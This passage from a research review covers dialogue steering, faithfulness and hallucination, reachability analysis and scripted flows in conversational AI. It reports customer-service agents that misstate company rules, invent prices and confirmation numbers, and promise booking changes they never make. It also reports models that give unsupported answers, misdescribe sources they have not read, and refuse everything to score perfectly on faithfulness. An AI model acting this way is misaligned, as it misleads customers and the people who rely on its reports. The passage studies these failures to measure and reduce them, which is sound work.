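With *p* = 0.2, the model leaves too early 36% of the time and stays too long 51.2% of the time. If the instruction raises *p* to 0.5, it stays too long only 12.5% of the time but leaves too early 75% of the time. Its chance of leaving at the right time hardly changes, from 12.8% to 12.5%. To reduce both errors, the model has to base its decision to leave on whether the topic is finished.

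Real models take some account of the answers, so the trade-off need not be this complete. But Sato and colleagues saw something similar with a much more detailed prompt, which gave GPT-4o everything they had learned from analysing successful chats. They also built a system that applies the same lessons outside the prompt. It generates several messages, rejects those that a trained judge rates as abrupt, and stops pursuing the fact once it has the answer.

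| GPT-4o with | Learned the fact | No abrupt message | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 74% | 38% | 16% |
| Detailed instructions | 92% | 22% | 18% |
| The system with a separate judge | 50% | 82% | 40% |

With detailed instructions, GPT-4o learned the fact more often but less smoothly, and its success rate barely changed. The difference between 16% and 18% is a single chat, because each system had 50. The system with a judge learned the fact less often but sent far fewer abrupt messages. It still more than doubled the success rate, because the chats in which it learned the fact were much more often smooth.

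A balance that works for one model may also fail with the next. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, developed and validated their interview prompts on GPT-4o. When they tried GPT-5 in pre-tests, it lost focus and asked so many probing questions that the interviews became far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o for the typed interviews in the main study. They give no figures for this comparison, and prompts written for GPT-5 might have worked well. Long interviews are a problem with either model, since people who typed their answers in the main study wrote less and less after about the tenth exchange.

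### Counting both errors

A test that counts only covered topics favours a model that touches on everything briefly, and one that rewards only detailed answers favours a model that never moves on. Anugraha and colleagues combine several goals in one score:

*U* = α*C* − β*L* + γ*E*

*C* is coverage of the planned subtopics, *L* is the number of questions asked, and *E* is coverage of relevant subtopics that the interviewee raised and the guide did not include. The weights α, β and γ set how much each goal counts. *E* is important because a digression that leads to a valuable discovery should not count as an error.

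Either error can still produce the same total score. In Anugraha and colleagues' experiment, each fully covered subtopic added 1/48 (α) to the score, and each turn after the first ten subtracted 1/72 (β). An interview that fully covers 24 of the 48 subtopics in ten turns scores 24/48 = 0.5. One that covers all 48 but takes 46 turns also scores 1 − 36/72 = 0.5. The shorter interview left out half the subtopics, while the longer one may have included many questions on subtopics that were already complete. They also report each system's highest average score at any point in the interview, so systems that carry on too long avoid the full penalty on that measure.

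To measure over-exploration and over-focusing, evaluators would have to examine each change of topic. They would count the information still missing when the model moved on, with credit if the model came back for it later, and the questions the model asked after a topic was complete. The two counts need to come from the same conversations and stay separate, so that a designer can see whether reducing one has increased the other. Evaluators also need to define "complete" in advance and apply the definition consistently, which is difficult even for planned subtopics. When Anugraha and colleagues compared their automated judge's coverage scores with those of human experts, the rank correlation was 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

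## Why does generated text depart from the material it should follow?

A model can stay on the right topic, and even make the right move, but still write something that its material does not support. Faithfulness is a text's agreement with the source, context or instruction it should follow, while factuality is its agreement with the facts of the world. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a patient record that lists pneumonia as the diagnosis and antibiotics as the treatment. A sentence reporting that the patient took amoxicillin may well be true, because doctors often prescribe it for pneumonia, but it is unfaithful because the record does not name the drug. Conversely, an assistant that repeats an out-of-date fee from its company's price list is faithful to the list but wrong about the fee.

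### Contradictions, additions and omissions

Researchers divide unfaithful text into intrinsic errors, which contradict the source, and extrinsic errors, which the source neither supports nor refutes. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both with a hotel assistant that must tell a customer the Pickwick Hotel has moderate prices. Saying that the hotel is in a high price range is an intrinsic error. If the assistant instead says that the Pickwick Hotel in San Diego has moderate prices, the error is extrinsic, because the source does not give the city. Researchers call both hallucinations, a word that other writers use for any false statement.

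In a conversation, the source includes the earlier turns as well as any documents, so a model that acts on a proposal the user has already rejected makes an intrinsic error. A reply can also fail by leaving something out. If the hotel assistant never mentions the price, the source may still support everything it does say, so neither category covers the omission. Some measures of faithfulness do count omissions.

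Researchers disagree about whether generated text may add true information that is missing from its source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, accept such additions because background knowledge can make a summary more useful. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers are more cautious, because nobody can check an addition against the source, but tolerate more additions in open-ended chat, where a reply also has to be engaging. A company that is responsible for what its assistant says has good reason to be cautious.

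### Evidence from before chatbots

Maynez and colleagues documented the problem in older text generators. They collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles. Neural systems wrote four, and the fifth was the journalist's opening sentence, which served as the reference. Three annotators marked unsupported words, and a summary counted as unfaithful if all three had marked at least one word as the same kind of error.

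| Summaries by | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic error | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer with pretraining | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists added unsupported details about as often as the systems did, but the journalists knew more than the article contained, and Maynez and colleagues presumed that their additions were true. The systems' additions were mostly false. The pretrained Transformer was the best of the four systems, and 26.9% of its summaries were faithful, while another 7.8% were unfaithful but true. The researchers reported that over 90% of extrinsic errors were false. That figure may be somewhat high because they counted a summary as true only if all three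 annotators agreed.

Two surveys published in 2022 describe the same problem in other tasks. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from data-to-text generation, in which a system turns a table into prose. The table gave Frank Lino's name, his date and place of birth and the caption of a photograph, but the output described him as a criminal defence attorney. In a translation example, the source is a Chinese sentence about Michael going to the bookstore on Thursday, and the output adds that he goes happily and with a friend.

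### How a model can neglect its source

Let *x* be the source and *y* = (*y*₁, …, *y*ₜ, …) the tokens of the text. Training adjusts the model to make the reference text as probable as possible, which means maximizing

log P(*y* | *x*) = Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *w*ₜ, *x*)

where *w*ₜ stands for all the tokens before *y*ₜ. Each term of the sum splits into two parts:

log P(*y*ₜ | *w*ₜ, *x*) = log P(*y*ₜ | *w*ₜ) + log [P(*y*ₜ | *w*ₜ, *x*) / P(*y*ₜ | *w*ₜ)]

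The first part measures how predictable the token is from the earlier tokens alone, and the second measures how much the source changes that prediction. Grammar and common phrases make most tokens predictable, so a model can score well on them through the first part.

Suppose a bank's price list gives £10 for a replacement card, but £5 was more common in the training data. After "A new card costs £", a model that makes little use of the list might give "10" a probability of 0.3, while one that uses it might give 0.9. The difference in log-probability is about 1.1, which is only 0.055 per token when averaged over a 20-token reply. The training objective also penalises a wrong fee no more than any other token that the model predicted equally badly.

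### From the training data to the finished reply

A model can learn to add unsupported details from the reference texts it is trained on. To build WIKIBIO, a dataset for writing short biographies, researchers paired the fact box of each Wikipedia article with the article's first sentence. Ji and colleagues cite a finding that 62% of those sentences contain information missing from the box. Training on such pairs makes a model more likely to add details that are not in the source, such as a date or profession, even though it often has no way to get them right.

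The same systems make far fewer errors when they learn from cleaner references. In figures collected by Li and colleagues, 60.7% of the summaries that the PEGASUS system wrote for the BBC articles were unfaithful, compared with 13.3% for a set of CNN and Daily Mail articles with better-supported references. The references may not explain the whole gap, because the BBC task also requires more rewording. *FEQA* (2020) reports that the same kind of system makes more factual errors in summary sentences that copy less from the source. Errors also persist when the training pairs match closely.

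Another cause is that knowledge from training can override the source. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 27 open-weight models in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. They told each model to answer only from a given passage and otherwise to reply "I don't know". For each of 791 questions, they used one passage with true facts and one with false facts. Gemma-4-31B gave the passage's answer 85.5% of the time when the facts were true and 42.1% of the time when they were false.

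Each question also came with a passage that lacked the necessary information. On average across four sets of questions, Gemma-4-31B answered anyway in 23.0% of these cases and declined to answer in 7.5% of cases where the passage was sufficient. In 34 of the 39 configurations, unsupported answers were more common than needless refusals (Zhang and colleagues count 35). Every model sometimes gave the right answer without finding it in the passage, and in most model families the larger ones did so more often.

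Reasoning raised the rate of unsupported answers in 10 of the 12 models, for example from 27.9% to 56.6% in Qwen3.6-27B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning often rewards a correct answer and treats "I don't know" as a failure. Their training experiments are consistent with this, since models trained on a larger share of answerable questions gave unsupported answers more often. The benchmark has no multi-turn conversations, so it does not show whether the tendency grows as a conversation gets longer.

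Errors in earlier tokens can also lead to new ones. During training, the earlier tokens *w*ₜ come from the reference, but in use they come from the model, a mismatch called exposure bias. Once the hotel assistant has written "San Diego", a sentence about the beach becomes more probable, although the source mentions neither. In a conversation, the effect can continue into later turns because the finished reply becomes part of the history.

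Sampling adds a further risk. A program that always took the most probable token would produce repetitive text, so chat systems usually draw at random from several candidates. If tokens that would make the reply unfaithful had a combined probability of 0.2% at each step, a program sampling from the full distribution would pick at least one of them in about 18% of 100-token replies. Ji and colleagues cite a study of dialogue systems in which sampling from the *k* most probable tokens, a common way to increase diversity, was associated with more hallucination.

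Faithfulness therefore trades off against diversity. Ji and colleagues describe a method that reduces the randomness as a sentence proceeds, because later tokens are more likely to be wrong. Copying whole sentences from the source is safer still, but it makes the text stiff, as the old templates did. Randomness may matter less for recent models. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, found that error rates stayed largely stable when they changed the temperature.

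### Measuring faithfulness

Older automatic measures, such as ROUGE, count the words that a text shares with a reference. They measure faithfulness poorly because replacing "moderate" with "high" in a sentence about a hotel changes its meaning but only one of its words. In the experiment by Maynez and colleagues, the rank correlation between ROUGE and human judgments of faithfulness was at most 0.20.

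Entailment measures did better, with a correlation of 0.43. They use a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. An early version, described by Li and colleagues, compares each sentence *o* of the output with each sentence *s* of the source:

score = (1/*n*) Σₒ maxₛ *N*(*s*, *o*)

Here *n* is the number of output sentences and *N*(*s*, *o*) is the estimated probability that *o* follows from *s*. The score works badly when the support for an output sentence is spread over several source sentences. If a price list has the £10 price of a card in one sentence and a half-price discount for members in another, "Members pay £5" is faithful but does not follow from either sentence alone. The average can also hide a serious error, since one false sentence in ten lowers the score by at most a tenth. A system can also get a perfect score by copying the first sentence of the source,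 whatever the user asked.

In question-answering measures, a program picks out phrases from the generated text, writes a question that each phrase answers, answers those questions from the source, and compares the two sets of answers. Maynez and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between the results and human judgments. In one of their examples, a summary said that Leeds United came back from 2-0 down to beat Huddersfield Town in a cup match. Annotators had marked part of it as unsupported, but the program's only question was which team Leeds had beaten, and the answer from the article matched. Later researchers improved these measures by choosing better components for each step.

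Many researchers now use a large language model as the judge. Fan and colleagues built one that extracts individual claims from a reply, finds the cited sources and reads the relevant parts. Its judgments of whether a source supported a claim matched the consensus of two human annotators in 87.9% of cases, while the annotators agreed with each other in 92.5%. This comparison covered about 120 claims from ten replies, all in one field.

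Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. Li and colleagues report that annotator agreement was 0.58 on whether a summary was faithful and 0.39 on the type of error, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such disagreement makes small differences between systems hard to interpret.

Even an accurate judge can reward the wrong behaviour. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) notes that a model which refuses every question gets a perfect faithfulness score because it never asserts anything false. When the prompt warned ChatGPT-5-mini against making things up, its faithfulness score rose in the same conditions where it stopped finding the answers. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving credit for a question only if the model both answers correctly when the passage contains enough information and declines when the information is missing. Olmo-3-7B declined correctly in 87.8%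 of cases but met both requirements on only 32.4% of questions. The best configuration, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, met both on 64.4%.

### Training against text that ignores the source

Duong and colleagues developed SCOPE, a training method that gives a model examples of fluent but unfaithful text and teaches it to avoid them. It needs no human labels for faithfulness. The method has three steps:

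1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on half of the available pairs of source and reference.
2. For each source in the other half, generate a corrupted text. At each token, the program uses the original pretrained model, without the source, with probability α. Otherwise, it uses the fine-tuned model with the source.
3. Train the fine-tuned model to prefer the reference to the corrupted text.

Both models continue the same earlier tokens, so the corrupted text stays fairly fluent and close to the subject. But some of its tokens come from the pretrained model's general predictions instead of the source. For the patient record, the corrupted text might name a drug or change the patient's age.

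The third step starts from the model from step 1 and uses the same preference loss that Wan and colleagues used against conversational inertia. The loss falls as the reference becomes more probable relative to the corrupted text. Unlike ordinary training, which only rewards the reference, this loss also penalizes a plausible alternative that departs from the source.

Values of α between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. If α is too low, the two texts are so similar that training lowers the probability of both, and the model starts to repeat itself. If it is too high, the corrupted text is so obviously wrong that the model learns little from it.

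Duong and colleagues tested SCOPE on four data-to-text datasets and three summarization datasets. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on four of the seven. The faithfulness scores come from entailment models, and the overlap scores (BLEU for the first row, ROUGE-L for the others) measure how closely the output matches the reference wording.

| Task | Faithfulness, ordinary fine-tuning | Faithfulness, SCOPE | Overlap, ordinary fine-tuning | Overlap, SCOPE |
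|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts into sentences (WebNLG) | 79.4 | 83.4 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| Summaries of chats (SAMSum) | 80.7 | 83.7 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| Summaries of BBC articles (XSum) | 56.3 | 65.1 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| Summaries of medical papers (PubMed) | 46.9 | 58.2 | 24.6 | 24.0 |

The alternatives gained less. Context-aware decoding, which lowers the probability of tokens that the model would choose without the source, reached 57.6 on the BBC articles and 52.7 on the medical papers. With SCOPE, however, the faithfulness score of the larger Llama-2-13B on restaurant descriptions fell from 93.4 to 91.6.

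The researchers chose α using the same kind of score that the table reports, so these gains may be somewhat inflated. In a separate check, human judges compared 125 pairs of sentences describing tables. They found SCOPE's version more faithful in 40.0% of cases, the ordinary version in 15.2%, and no difference in the rest.

The large fall in overlap on the BBC articles may not be a loss, because most of the journalists' sentences contain unsupported details and a more faithful summary should resemble them less. More surprisingly, training towards such references still improved faithfulness. This is probably because the corrupted texts departed from the source even further, so preferring the references to them still favoured faithfulness. SCOPE's experiments used single outputs from older models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, so its value in long conversations is unknown.

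### Faithfulness over several turns

Recent models still make many unsupported claims in conversation. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and coding, and had a separate language model ask two follow-up questions for each. The tested models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A claim counted as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support it. In coding, a reply failed if it used a package or function that did not exist.

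Web search lowered the average error rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. Most of the remaining errors concerned what the sources contain. On research questions with web search, 6.4% of GPT-5.2's claims had a faulty reference, but the cited work failed to support 51.6%. This is partly because the models could not open many papers that exist only as PDFs, and then described papers they had not read in full. Such descriptions are unfaithful to the cited source, but they do not show that the models misread it.

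Error rates rose over the three turns in the tasks with citations and fell in coding, where the follow-up questions narrowed the problem. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own mistakes. They found that 3% to 20% of the wrong references in first replies appeared again later. If most wrong references never reappear, repetition can explain only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder than the opening ones.

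Language models can depart from the source material even when they are given the right documents. For *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of conversations about supplied passages, annotators corrected a language model's draft on 92% of turns. Some corrections were for incomplete or unnatural wording, so the share of unfaithful drafts is lower. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), an entry in a competition based on this benchmark, notes that even strong systems struggle to give faithful answers and to stay coherent in late turns. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extends the sharding experiments to questions that require several pieces of evidence. Retrieval improved the answers, but with every retrieval method they were still worse on average when the question arrived in pieces than when it arrived all at once.

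*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on customer service. Three models acted as agents for an airline and an online shop. Their instructions included the company's rules, and a language model played the customer. GPT-5 judged whether each agent correctly described the rules and reported data from the company's systems. A conversation failed if the agent made even one misstatement.

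| Conversations without a misstatement | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: company rules | 83% | 80% | 66% |
| Shop: data | 97% | 91% | 59% |
| Airline: company rules | 88% | 81% | 49% |
| Airline: data | 99% | 91% | 45% |

GPT-5 almost always reported data correctly but misstated a rule in more than a tenth of conversations. Mistral-Large-3 invented prices, confirmation numbers and flight details. Many of these conversations still ended with the right change in the company's database. Cao and colleagues then also required correct statements, permitted actions and proper attention to the customer's wishes and questions. Between 27% and 78% of the apparent successes failed these stricter requirements, depending on the model and the company.

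The researchers then read all 131 such cases from the airline and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. The judge had therefore flagged most of these cases correctly, but this check did not measure how many misstatements it missed. Misstated rules made up 26% to 48% of the violations in these cases, so wording was a large part of the problem for every model.

### The right move in the wrong words

A controller might tell the hotel assistant to inform the customer that the Pickwick Hotel's prices are moderate. Some agents ignore such advice, and even one that accepts it can add a city, leave out the price or call the hotel expensive. If Mistral-Large-3 wrote the messages for the airline and its wording did not improve, 55% of conversations would still contain false data even with a controller that always chose correctly.

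A false statement also affects the moves that follow. In a recurring GPT-5 error, the customer confirms a change and the agent promises to make it but never does. The company's database then shows the old booking while the customer believes it has changed. A controller that reads only the database would not detect that the customer needs a correction.

When the move has definite content, a program can compare the reply with it before sending. Ji and colleagues describe a training reward that makes this kind of comparison by counting the differences between the details in the dialogue act and those in the generated sentence. Such a count catches a missing or altered price, but a program that looks only for the hotel's name and price could miss an unauthorized promise of a free room upgrade.

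## Can one work out which outcomes a conversation can be steered to?

Benchmarks measure how often models fail at particular tasks, but a designer cannot use them to work out in advance whether any sequence of messages would bring a given model to a given outcome. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots, has tools for such questions. *GenCtrl*, published in January 2026 by researchers from Apple and two universities, applies these tools to dialogue. It estimates which outcomes a user's messages can produce, and from how many different openings.

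### A dialogue as a control system

A control system has a state, which is its condition, and an input, which is what someone does to it. Its dynamics are the rule that produces the next state, and its measured output is the quantity of interest. In a heated room, for example, the input is the heater's setting and the measured output is the thermometer reading.

In a dialogue, the state *x*ₜ is the model's reply at turn *t*, and *x*₀ is the text that opens the conversation. The input *u*ₜ is usually the user's message, though it could also be an edit to the model's activations like those DIAL makes. The dynamics φ are the model itself, and a program *h* measures each reply:

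*x*ₜ = φ(*x*ₜ₋₁, …, *x*₀; *u*ₜ₋₁, …, *u*₀)

*y*ₜ = *h*(*x*ₜ)

Each reply therefore depends on all earlier replies and inputs. (The state here is the text of a reply, not the dialogue state that older systems kept.)

The ICLR 2026 version of *GenCtrl* illustrates this with a user who wants a string of five characters. The model first writes "A string", which has eight. The user points this out, and the model writes "Cake", which has four. After another correction, it writes "Cakes". The measured outputs are *y*₁ = 8, *y*₂ = 4 and *y*₃ = 5.

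### Reachability is different from average success

An outcome is reachable from an opening *x*₀ at turn *t* if some sequence of inputs produces it:

*R*(*x*₀, *t*) = { *y* : some inputs *u*₀, …, *u*ₜ₋₁ give *yₜ* = *y* }

The model is controllable on a set of outcomes if there is a turn by which every opening can reach all of them.

A benchmark average measures how often a model does what the user requested, whereas an outcome is reachable if the model can produce it even once, whether or not it was the one requested. Suppose a model always writes one character too many. It fails every request for a length from 1 to 10, yet it reaches nine of those ten lengths, and a user who noticed the pattern could get them by asking for one character fewer. Conversely, a model that obeys 99% of requests is not controllable if it never produces an odd number after one particular opening. Reachability is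 closer to aptitude than to reliability, because bad runs do not count against it. The researchers separately measure how well the result matches the request, which they call calibration.

### How many dialogues it takes

Nobody can try every message, so the procedure samples them. The designer chooses a distribution of inputs, a turn and a program that measures replies. For one opening, the procedure draws inputs at random, runs the dialogue to the chosen turn and measures the last reply. It repeats this *m* times, and the outcomes that appear form the estimated reachable set. For a continuous quantity such as formality, it divides the range into *N* intervals and counts values within a tolerance γ of a sampled value as reachable.

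With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample contains every outcome that occurs in at least a share *p* of such dialogues, provided that

*m* ≥ max( *N*, log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*) )

An outcome with a share of at least *p* is absent from *m* independent dialogues with probability at most (1 − *p*)ᵐ. The probability that at least one of *N* such outcomes is absent is therefore at most *N*(1 − *p*)ᵐ.

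Suppose a designer wants to know which lengths from 1 to 10 characters a model's third reply can have when the conversation opens with "Hello". With *N* = 10 and both *p* and δ at 0.05, the formula gives log(0.005) / log(0.95) = 103.3, so 104 dialogues are enough. Each consists of a request for a random length and two corrections. If only lengths 1 to 8 appear, the designer can be 95% confident that 9 and 10 each occur in less than 5% of such dialogues. This does not prove that no message can produce them, since a request to repeat the word "chocolate" would probably get a nine-character reply.

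Ruling out rarer outcomes takes more samples. In the paper's example on toxicity, with eight intervals and *p* = 0.001, the researchers say 2,204 samples are needed, but their formula gives 5,073. They seem to have mixed base-10 and natural logarithms. With 2,204 samples, the formula guarantees only 12% confidence, not 95%.

To estimate controllability, the program repeats the procedure for *k* random openings and keeps only the outcomes that appear for every one. The target is the set of outcomes that at least a share 1 − α of openings can reach. The required number of openings is

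*k* ≥ log(ε δ′) / log(1 − α)

where ε limits the error from outcomes wrongly kept, and δ′ is the accepted risk of exceeding that limit. In the experiments, α and the tolerance γ were 0.1, while *p*, ε and the overall risk of error were 0.05. For ten possible outcomes, the cheapest design that satisfies both formulas has 61 openings with 203 dialogues each, or about 12,400 dialogues.

The guarantee requires independent samples and a bounded measurement, but no knowledge of how the model works. The number of dialogues it requires does not depend on how many turns each one has. In a check with Gemma3-4B, 104 samples met the guaranteed confidence level, and about 40 would have been enough.

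The procedure is stricter than the researchers describe. They state that it never drops an outcome that belongs in the target set, but it drops any outcome that even one tested opening cannot reach. An outcome that 99% of openings can reach has only a 54% chance (0.99⁶¹) of surviving a test of 61 openings. The procedure may therefore drop outcomes that are reachable from nearly every opening, though survival is good evidence of controllability.

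### What small models could reach

The main experiments used SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Another model wrote the openings. In the formality task, a simulated user asked for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, and a trained classifier scored the reply. If the reply missed the target, the user stated the target and the score and said whether the reply was too formal or too informal. The table shows what share of the requested range was in the estimated controllable set after five turns, when the first request included five examples.

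| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | under 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Even or odd number | under 100% | 100% | under 100% |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | under 80% | under 80% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. Qwen3-4B had full coverage on formality and on even and odd numbers but the lowest coverage on word length, where it often gave stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". SmolLM3-3B usually gave the even or odd number requested, yet it did not count as controllable. The procedure is strict enough that one bad opening could have caused that result.

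The word-length figures deserve less weight than the others. At a tolerance of 0.1, the range has 80 intervals, so if requests were spread evenly, a model that followed every request exactly would produce each interval about 1.25% of the time. The guarantee covers only outcomes that occur at least 5% of the time. By a rough calculation, chance alone would cut such a model's coverage to about 90%, too small a drop to explain coverage of 7% or 18%. The prompt also wrongly gave "Stop redistribution!" as a sentence with an average word length of 10 letters, when the average is 9.

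Without examples, the controllable set for formality grew over five turns, but no model covered the whole range. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached more of the range in one turn with examples than in five turns of feedback without them, while the opposite was true of SmolLM3-3B.

Coverage increased with model size among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on all three tasks where the researchers compared sizes. But without examples, even the 14-billion model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly* points out that the experiments included no leading models, so the figures are weak evidence about them.

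Feedback did not reliably bring the replies closer to the target. When the user requested 25.65% formality, Qwen3-4B went from 12.27% to 25.24% after one correction. When the user requested 96.31%, its replies stayed between 99.6% and 99.8%, and its fifth reply was identical to its second. These replies were all within the tolerance of 0.1, but the simulated user kept objecting. Other dialogues overshot the target. Engineers normally want proof that a feedback loop settles, and there is no such proof for prompting. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) makes this criticism of an earlier proposal to treat several rounds of prompting as an optimal control problem.

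### What a measured attribute leaves out

A reply can have the right score and still be useless. When asked for a story with 96.31% formality, Qwen3-4B first gave an answer that was 99.72% formal but contained no story. It restated the instruction in elaborate language.

Changing one attribute can also change others. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) reports that when users asked Llama3.3-70B to change a text's reading difficulty but not its formality, the formality often changed too. An estimate that covers only reading difficulty would miss this side effect.

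Measuring several attributes together is possible but takes many dialogues. Three attributes with ten levels each have 1,000 combinations. If every combination is equally likely, *p* can be no higher than 0.001, and one opening needs about 9,900 dialogues for 95% confidence. Related attributes produce fewer combinations in practice, but the researchers acknowledge that the method scales poorly and recommend coarse categories such as safe and unsafe.

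Some outcomes also depend on the whole conversation. A bank needs its agent to obtain consent before changing a password, but *h* takes only the latest reply as input, so it cannot check that order. The designer could give *h* the full transcript instead, but would still need a reliable way to judge whether the agent followed the procedure.

### Why other control-theoretic studies sound more optimistic

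Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat each token as a step and the whole text so far as the state. They searched for short prompts that, placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make Llama-7b, Falcon-7b or Falcon-40b rank a chosen token as the most likely continuation. With at most ten added tokens, they could produce the token that actually came next in Wikipedia at least 97% of the time, and any of the model's 75 most likely tokens at least 85% of the time. Sometimes four tokens or fewer were enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

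These results are compatible with the failures in *GenCtrl*. Bhargava and colleagues used an optimization algorithm to find prompts that controlled a single token, so their results show that a suitable input exists, even if no user would think of it. The later experiments used ordinary requests and measured whole replies, so they show what a particular kind of user is likely to get.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on control, which *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) restates. In one attention layer, *k* added tokens cannot produce a target if the fixed text pushes the result away from it by more than *k*γ, where γ here depends on the layer's weights and the fixed text. Longer prompts can therefore counter a larger push. But the limit applies to a single layer and does not identify which replies a complete model can give.

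*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) reaches the most general positive conclusion. It proves that a well-trained model is controllable within the space of meanings, under conditions that it considers today's models largely to meet. It warns that an adversary could then steer a model to any state. *GenCtrl* objects that such theories often rest on impractical assumptions. Dongre and colleagues, whose drift equation belongs to the same tradition, study where a conversation settles rather than where a user can steer it.

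### From sampled requests to real users

*GenCtrl* states that its guarantee holds only for the chosen inputs, openings and measurement. Its simulated user specifies formality to two decimal places and learns the exact score of every reply. Real users rarely have a numerical target or a way to score replies.

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate what a model can produce from what people get out of it. If *r* is the value of a text to the user, the total shortfall splits into two gaps:

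*r*(best possible) − *r*(obtained) = [*r*(best possible) − *r*(best producible)] + [*r*(best producible) − *r*(obtained)]

To isolate the second gap, the study had people steer a model towards a text it had already produced, so the first gap was zero. In the language-model part, 62 participants saw an original headline and a rewritten version, and had five attempts to make the model reproduce the rewrite. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other raters were very satisfied with the results only 17% of the time, and the last attempt was closer to the target than the first in only about half of cases.

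The participants could not use words that appeared only in the target headline, which made the task harder than many real ones, and "very satisfied" was the highest of four grades. Even so, the result shows that people can fail to obtain an output that a model is known to be able to produce.

Improvement that comes from making more attempts can also look like better steering. In a larger experiment with image generators, Vafa and colleagues had a language model rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the target or the resulting image. With the same number of attempts, the best of these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the improvement that people did. A sampled reachable set can overstate control in the same way, because it includes outcomes that the user reached by luck.

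## What do scripts, state machines and other hand-written flows add?

Sampling can estimate which outcomes a conversation may reach, but a bank needs certainty that some never occur, such as a new password without the customer's consent. To get it, a designer can write down the permitted course and have a program enforce it. The simplest such program is a state machine, which is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states. A table of rules δ gives the next state *s*′ for the current state *s* and an event *e*, such as a correct phone number:

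*s*′ = δ(*s*, *e*)

The designer also lists what the system may do in each state. The program stores the state and applies the rules, while the language model usually identifies the event in a message and writes the reply.

### The bank's procedure in four messages

The password procedure needs four states: unverified, verified, consent given and password set. Suppose a customer sends four messages and leaves the expected path in the last three.

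| The customer | What the model identifies | What the program decides | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a new password | A password request | Stay in "unverified" and request two personal details | A question about date of birth and phone number |
| Gives a date of birth and asks what a new card costs | One detail and a question about fees | The date is correct but a detail is missing, so stay, and allow an answer from the price list | The fee, then a question about the phone number |
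| Gives the phone number and demands the password at once | The second detail and a demand to skip ahead | The number is correct, so move to "verified" and ask for consent | A question about whether to replace the password now |
| Answers "I suppose so" | Consent, or an unclear answer | If consent, set the password; if unclear, stay and ask again | A report of the change, or the question again |

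Only the program can operate the password system, so the model cannot change the password early, even if it wrongly writes that it has. But the program depends on the model to interpret the customer's messages. If the model classifies a reluctant "I suppose so" as consent, the program will change the password without real agreement, even though it followed its rules exactly. The designer must also foresee how conversations might depart from the expected steps. Without a rule for customers whose phone number has changed, the program will keep prompting them for the old one.

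### A script whose sections the model closes itself

Designers differ in how much of this work they leave to the model. *Script-Based Dialog Policy Planning for LLM-Powered Conversational Agents* (Wasenmüller, Hilbert and Benzmüller, 2024) describes a therapy chatbot that leaves most of it to the model. The chatbot's script is ordinary text that a psychologist can write. It has eight sections, each with several tasks and a rule about which section may follow. After each patient message, a model judges whether the current section is complete, chooses the next one if it is, and writes the reply.

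A section covers several tasks because the researchers expected that giving the model a new instruction before every reply would make the conversation unnatural. The model can change the order of the tasks, skip a question that the patient has already answered, or follow a digression and come back.

The researchers generated 100 dialogues between GPT-4o-mini and simulated patients. In half of them, one call to the model did all three jobs, and in the other half each job had its own call.

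| Share of section changes | One call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| The old section was complete | 45.5% | 35.7% |
| The next reply fitted the conversation | 96.9% | 87.6% |
| The script allowed the new section | 86.8% | 94.2% |

GPT-4o judged the first two rows strictly. Most sections it marked incomplete lacked only a detail, such as asking whether the patient had more questions. Over 80% of the forbidden moves went straight from choosing an exercise to saying goodbye, almost always because the patient wanted none of the exercises or asked to stop. The script had no route for such a patient, and a strict state machine would have kept offering exercises, so breaking the script was probably the better choice.

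The experiment included no human patients and no unscripted chatbot for comparison, so it shows that the design works technically but not that the script improves anything. The lead author co-founded a company that develops a mental-health chatbot.

### Declaring what the task needs

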